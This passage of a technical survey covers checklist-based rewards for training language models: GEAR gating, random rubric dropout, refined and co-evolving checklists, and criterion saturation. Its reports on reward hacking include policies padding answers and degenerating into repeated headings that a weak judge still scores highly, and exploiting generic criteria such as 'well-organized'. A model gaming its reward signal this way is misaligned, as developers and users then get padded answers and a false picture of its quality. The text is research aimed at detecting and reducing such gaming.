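A plain sum would use 0.9. A hard gate would treat the accuracy criterion as failed and use 0. A weak prerequisite would use 0.612.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with group comparison on medical, writing and legal tasks, with three runs for each reward. A larger judge than the one used in training gave the scores, which are averaged over the three tasks.

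| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Plain sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating used the same links as GEAR but did worse than ignoring them. The links were still useful. In a medical test with Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR scored 62.9 and the plain sum scored 56.7. Rewiring the links at random gave 55.8, so discounting criteria arbitrarily does not help. Using the real links with a single retention factor gave 60.4.

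Writing the conditions into the criteria, while still adding them up as before, produced a little over half of GEAR's gain. For example, the criterion for using evidence well would also require the evidence to be accurate. So part of the problem GEAR corrects comes from how the checklist is worded.

GEAR still discards much of the credit that its own links allow. When the judge passed both a criterion and its condition, GEAR kept only 27% of the criterion's score on average, compared with 19% for hard gating. On a smaller set of cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65% and hard gating kept 23%. GEAR plausibly gets better results because it keeps more of the deserved credit.

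These scores measure how well answers meet checklists, so a higher score could still come from padding. Human evaluators compared answers from the models trained with GEAR and with the plain sum, and preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of decided pairs. That is better evidence of an improvement, though the evaluators were not medical or legal experts. The comparison also doesn't show whether either trained model answered better than the untrained one.

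### Why the results on hard rules disagree

All-or-nothing rewards helped with instructions, and groups of criteria judged with a single verdict helped with medical answers, but hard gating hurt in GEAR's experiments. Noise in the judging is one likely reason. When credit requires several correct verdicts, each verdict adds a chance of a false fail, and hard gating adds the risk of a wrong link between criteria. When people checked 180 of GEAR's links, 91.7% were valid, and 87.3% of the valid ones had the right type, so about one link in five was invalid or had the wrong type. A wrong link in a hard gate can cancel credit that the answer earned, while a retention factor of 0.6 or 0.2 leaves some of it.

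The retention factor probably matters more than the uncertainty in the judge's probabilities. Fan and colleagues note that these probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so adding them up is much like counting yes/no verdicts. If the judge confidently but wrongly fails a strong prerequisite, GEAR still gives a fifth of the credit for the criterion that depends on it.

Grouped medical criteria avoid some of this noise because the judge gives one verdict per group instead of separate verdicts that are multiplied together. He and colleagues reduced the noise by training their judge on human verdicts.

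The strength of the training signal also differs. AdvancedIF checklists average 6 to 10 criteria, and the untrained models in the two instruction-following studies already met all of them on 29% to 51% of prompts. If the training prompts were similarly difficult, most groups of responses would have contained both successes and failures. Almost no response would earn the same reward on a medical checklist of 30 criteria, because it would have to meet all 30.

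The tests also favor different policies. AdvancedIF gives no credit for a nearly complete answer, while GEAR's tests give credit for every criterion met. A hard gate rewards partial success less during training, which could lower a policy's score on GEAR's tests even if it made fewer serious mistakes. The physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* might have detected such an improvement, but nobody has used them to compare hard gating with GEAR.

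A joint requirement makes the most sense when every criterion in it is necessary. A user who asks for five hikes in order of length wants both the right number and the right order. The medical groups include every criterion on the original checklist, so completing a group can still require many details the patient doesn't need. Policies trained on the grouped rewards wrote 9,600 to 11,500 characters per answer, compared with 11,700 with the summed reward and 3,000 before training.

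## What happens when the checklist stays fixed while the policy improves

Most training runs use the same criteria throughout, however they weight or group them. As the policy changes, a list that suited it at the start can stop being useful.

As the policy improves, some criteria become saturated, meaning that every response in a group meets them. These criteria no longer help distinguish the responses, so judge errors account for a larger share of the differences in reward. Suppose a judge randomly reverses 5% of its verdicts on 20 equally weighted criteria. When the policy meets each criterion half the time, these errors account for 19% of the variance in the summed reward. If every response then meets 15 of the criteria and the other five stay at 50%, errors account for 48%, because the judge still wrongly fails some of the 15. Group comparison magnifies these errors as if they were real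 differences between responses.

Another reason is that checklist generators attach the same generic criteria, such as "well-organized", to many prompts. *Rubric Dropout* gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. The summary satisfies "well-organized" whatever the answer says, so training reinforces it at every step. In contrast, a trick for listing the warning signs of a heart attack earns reward only on questions about chest pain. A generic criterion can therefore shape the policy more than a specific one, even if its weight on each checklist is small.

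### Two judges that drift apart

*Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3 models with a summed reward on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered questions from a separate benchmark, HealthBench Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. GPT-4o-mini scored these answers, and so did a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token.

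With Qwen3-8B in medicine, the reference score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every one of them hit the length limit. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations, the training reward also rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

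A reference judge that was always stricter than the other judge would give lower scores throughout, but its scores wouldn't fall while the other's rose. A judge that becomes stricter as the answers' style changes could produce this pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that their test can't rule this out.

The fixed checklist is probably not the only reason HealthBench scores fell with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. With their strong judge, scores levelled off instead, although the checklists were just as fixed. False passes were common with GPT-4o-mini, which at step 600 passed 88% of the medical test criteria that earn points, while the reference judge passed 49%. On the training prompts, GPT-4o-mini's average reward had reached 98%. With so little left to gain, differences in reward between responses must have come from a few remaining criteria or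 from the judge's inconsistency.

### Leaving out criteria at random

To address this, the researchers leave out a random share of each checklist, usually 30% or 50%, when calculating the reward. The code makes a new selection at every step and keeps at least three criteria. It leaves out the same criteria for all responses to a prompt, so that the group comparison is between answers scored on the same criteria. The judge still gives all its verdicts in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls. Testing always uses the full checklist.

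Let $d_k$ be the number of points by which criterion k puts a response ahead of its group's average, or behind it if negative. If the code drops each criterion independently with probability f, the response's total lead u has

$$E[u] = (1-f)\sum_k d_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

The factor 1 − f is the same for every response, so dividing by the group's spread cancels it. That spread also depends on which criteria remain, so expected advantages can change slightly. Dropping criteria mainly affects the variance, which makes reward unreliable for a habit that earns it through one criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 10 points, one because of a single criterion worth 10 and the other because of ten criteria worth 1 each. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 5 on average. But the first leads by 10 on half the steps and has no lead on the others,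 while the second almost always keeps some lead, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. But dropout also makes essential, heavily weighted criteria unreliable. On steps that drop the criterion about calling emergency services, an answer that omits the call can win the comparison. The researchers mention never dropping certain criteria as a possible extension, but they didn't test it.

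Duplicates weaken the method. One RubricHub checklist, about the age at which children get an elbow injury called nursemaid's elbow, has three criteria that all ask the answer to say that the injury becomes less common after age five. If the code drops half the criteria independently, all three disappear together with probability

$$0.5^3 = 0.125$$

On the other 87.5% of steps, at least one copy still rewards the same sentence. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, which raises the probability of dropping every copy to 50%. But it can also group different requirements that are worded similarly. On the same checklist, it groups the criterion for naming the condition with the one for giving its usual age range.

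The table gives the average reference score over steps 400 to 600, in percent, for independent dropout.

| Policy | Medicine: none | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: none | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

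Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the 8B policy's reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropped, and 16.4 points with 50% dropped. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5%, about ten points more than the best late average in the table. To know when to stop, a developer would need a reference judge or a signal such as the one Mahmoud and colleagues took from the policy's own probabilities.

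The gains in medicine are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers ran the 4B medical policy twice with 50% of the criteria dropped, and the second run scored 23.1, within a tenth of a point of the score without dropout. They ran almost every other setting only once. The 8B policy's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are larger than the difference between the two 4B runs. Xia, Xu and Shi found in separate experiments that dropping criteria at random raised the HealthBench score by about 2 points.

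Block Dropout beat independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain came from the 4B medical policy, where the researchers compared the later run of each method. Averaging both runs of each method reduces that gain to less than a point.

The researchers also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ. Its average in medicine late in training was 27.0, below the 28.2 of the unmodified sum, and the judges disagreed more often about which criteria its answers met. The researchers suggest that the criteria with the most varied verdicts are often the ones the policy is learning to game. But their version left out POW3R's balancing across categories and its gradual updates. The 1.2-point gap also comes from single runs and is much smaller than the difference between the two 4B runs.

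### Writing harder criteria before training

*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that random dropout leaves every badly written criterion on the list, and repairs checklists before training instead. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also change the list in advance, adding criteria that separate excellent responses from very good ones. These criteria should take longer to saturate.

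Their theoretical claim is that errors among the highest-scoring responses do most of the damage. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the original responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also assume that the training reward has the same spread but may rank the responses wrongly. The expected quality of the trained policy's responses is

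$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where q(u) is the true quality of a response with reward u. With β at 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth by reward, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. Misjudging poor responses therefore hardly matters.

The assumptions exclude much of what makes reward hacking dangerous. The theorem treats the reward as a function of true quality, so equally good answers always get the same score, and padding can't raise one answer's score above another's. The loss is limited if the reward only reverses the order within the top tenth, because even the worst answer there is better than 90% of the original answers. Larger losses require the reward to rank mediocre answers at the top.

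In one method, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist from the prompt, compares two strong responses, and adds or sharpens criteria to capture the difference between them. Further rounds score all the candidate responses with the new list and compare the top two. In an example about a patient with serious symptoms, one comparison added a criterion that the response must say urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis. Only one of two previously tied responses met it.

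They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each version of the checklists, using a summed reward. The table shows the medical results. The "good" responses come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the "great" ones come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where they come from a wider set of strong models.

| Checklist | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 21.7% | 30.0% |
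| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% |

In long runs, policies trained on the original checklists peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined checklists also declined, but much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged which responses won, which may have favored the policies trained on its criteria. The HealthBench scores, which use physicians' criteria instead, show much the same pattern.

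Refining the checklists only modestly improved how well they ranked strong responses. On pairs written by Qwen3-8B, the original checklists agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, counting ties as wrong. Refining them with four great pairs raised agreement to 49.2%. Refining with diverse pairs raised it to only 47.9% but produced the better policy, so accuracy among the best responses doesn't fully explain the gains.

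### Rewriting the list during training

A checklist written in advance can't cover everything the policy will learn, so other methods revise it during training. In *EvoLM* (2026), one model alternates between learning to answer prompts and learning to write checklists. Its criteria become more specific. After training, 19.3% of them name an expected value, compared with 6.9% for an untrained model.

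Rewriting the checklist often doesn't guarantee that responses get different scores. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this scheme with fixed turns and tested it on 100 prompts. All eight responses to a prompt got the same reward on 27% to 32% of prompts through step 800, and on 44% at step 1,000.

RACE starts rewriting the checklist only when rewards stay high and nearly identical. It trains the policy on groups of responses whose rewards differ. When varied responses get almost the same reward, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair, and later trains the model to write checklists that widen the score gap between them. Because the old checklist decides which response in a pair counts as better, this training can reinforce a wrong ranking but cannot correct it.

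Saturation continued under RACE but did not grow. Overall, every response got the same reward in 24.5% of groups, and in 95.5% of those groups that reward was at least 0.8 out of 1. The average spread of rewards within groups still shrank, from 0.073 to 0.064. On eight benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the policy averaged 73.0%, against 71.3% for EvoLM and 71.0% for training on fixed checklists written by GPT-4.1. These benchmarks have known answers, so padding can't explain the gain. But Chen and colleagues used whole-list scoring with a very small judge, and a summed reward might behave differently.

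*RuACT* works on individual criteria, and treats those that no response meets differently from those that every response meets. The combined share of these two kinds was about the same at every checkpoint examined in its medical training, so the problem was there from early on.

For criteria that no response meets, the method uses the policy as its own teacher. It puts at most three of these criteria in the prompt and has a frozen copy of the policy write a guided response. If this response scores higher than every ordinary one, which happened 45% of the time, the policy learns to imitate the word probabilities of the copy that was given the criteria. After 200 steps, the policy met 42.9% of the criteria that no response had met at the start in at least one of eight responses, without having the criteria in its prompt. Ordinary group comparison reached 35.0%.

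When every response meets a criterion, a model proposes narrower "child" criteria. "Lists warning signs" might become "mentions pain spreading to the arm" and "mentions shortness of breath". The code keeps up to three children that some current responses meet and others don't, and gives them half of the parent's weight, so the topic counts for no more than before.

With Qwen3-4B, the full method raised the average score on four medical and science tests, all graded with checklists, from 56.5% to 59.1%. A separate check measured how often the rewards agreed with an independent model's judgment of which response was better. Adding the new child criteria raised agreement from 57.7% to 60.8%. When the researchers mismatched the child criteria, the rewards separated even more pairs of responses, but agreement fell to 53.6%. A new criterion can therefore restore differences in reward without measuring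 anything worthwhile.

### Whether new criteria stay hard

If a policy learns to satisfy new criteria as easily as the old ones, rewriting the checklist only postpones the problem. Tian, Xu and colleagues tracked this in *RARE* (2026) while training Qwen3-4B to write video scripts. Their judge grades scripts on each criterion using a scale of a few points instead of yes or no. When all eight scripts get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 may replace it with one that targets a remaining difference between them, and the judge rescores the same scripts before the policy learns from them.

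In one case, all eight scripts contained every element the user asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. A script that revealed its ghost to be a fear of failure got zero, because that explanation left the supernatural events unexplained.

The researchers compared replacements that check for a desired quality with ones that check for a flaw. Scores are out of 100 on twelve fixed measures, averaged over four runs.

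| Checklist for each prompt | Script quality | New criteria that later saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 72.0 | – |
| Replacements seek a quality | 74.0 | 34.1% |
| Replacements seek a flaw | 75.8 | 24.5% |
| Both kinds | 74.6 | 36.3% |

Roughly a quarter to a little over a third of the new criteria stopped separating responses by the next pass through the data, and the rest stayed useful for at least that long. Criteria against flaws did better on both counts, which fits Mahmoud and colleagues' argument that checklists include too few faults. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and graded the final scripts, but human raters also favored the flaw-based version, preferring its scripts in 38 of 60 pairs and those from the fixed checklist in 13.

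*RuACT* found that as the policy improves, it gets harder to find criteria that still separate the responses. During training, the share of proposed child criteria that every response already met rose from 43.5% to 54.0%.

How a method chooses its new criteria also matters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a research assistant whose developers kept adding rules against exploits as they appeared in training. According to *EvoRubric* (2026), GPT-4.1 writes DR Tulu's new criteria from current responses, and a filter removes the uninformative ones. *RARE* adapted this approach to scripts, and the adapted version scored 70.4, below the fixed checklist's 72.0. This version kept the new criteria on which scores varied most, but the mismatched children in *RuACT* show that varied scores can be worthless.

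Replacing a saturated criterion also removes a safeguard. Even if every answer already tells the user to call emergency services, the criterion for that advice would penalize any later answer that left it out. Once another criterion replaces it, the policy can drop the advice without penalty. *RuACT* avoids this by keeping the parent criterion at half weight. Tian and colleagues remove the parent criterion, but they report that later scripts still largely met the earlier requirements.

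Fan and Yoon also warn that criteria revised in light of the policy's responses may drift towards what the policy already does. Their method therefore accepts a revision only if it clarifies a criterion's wording without changing what it requires, and brings the verdicts closer to those of a reference panel. By the end of training, the method had revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria.

A new policy trained on the final checklists from the start scored 9.0 on the accuracy part of HealthBench Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below the 10.6 from ordinary training with a fixed list. The method that revised its checklists during training, and also changed how the judge gives credit, scored 13.0. These are single runs, but they suggest that the final checklists suited the mistakes of a policy late in training, rather than being better at every stage.
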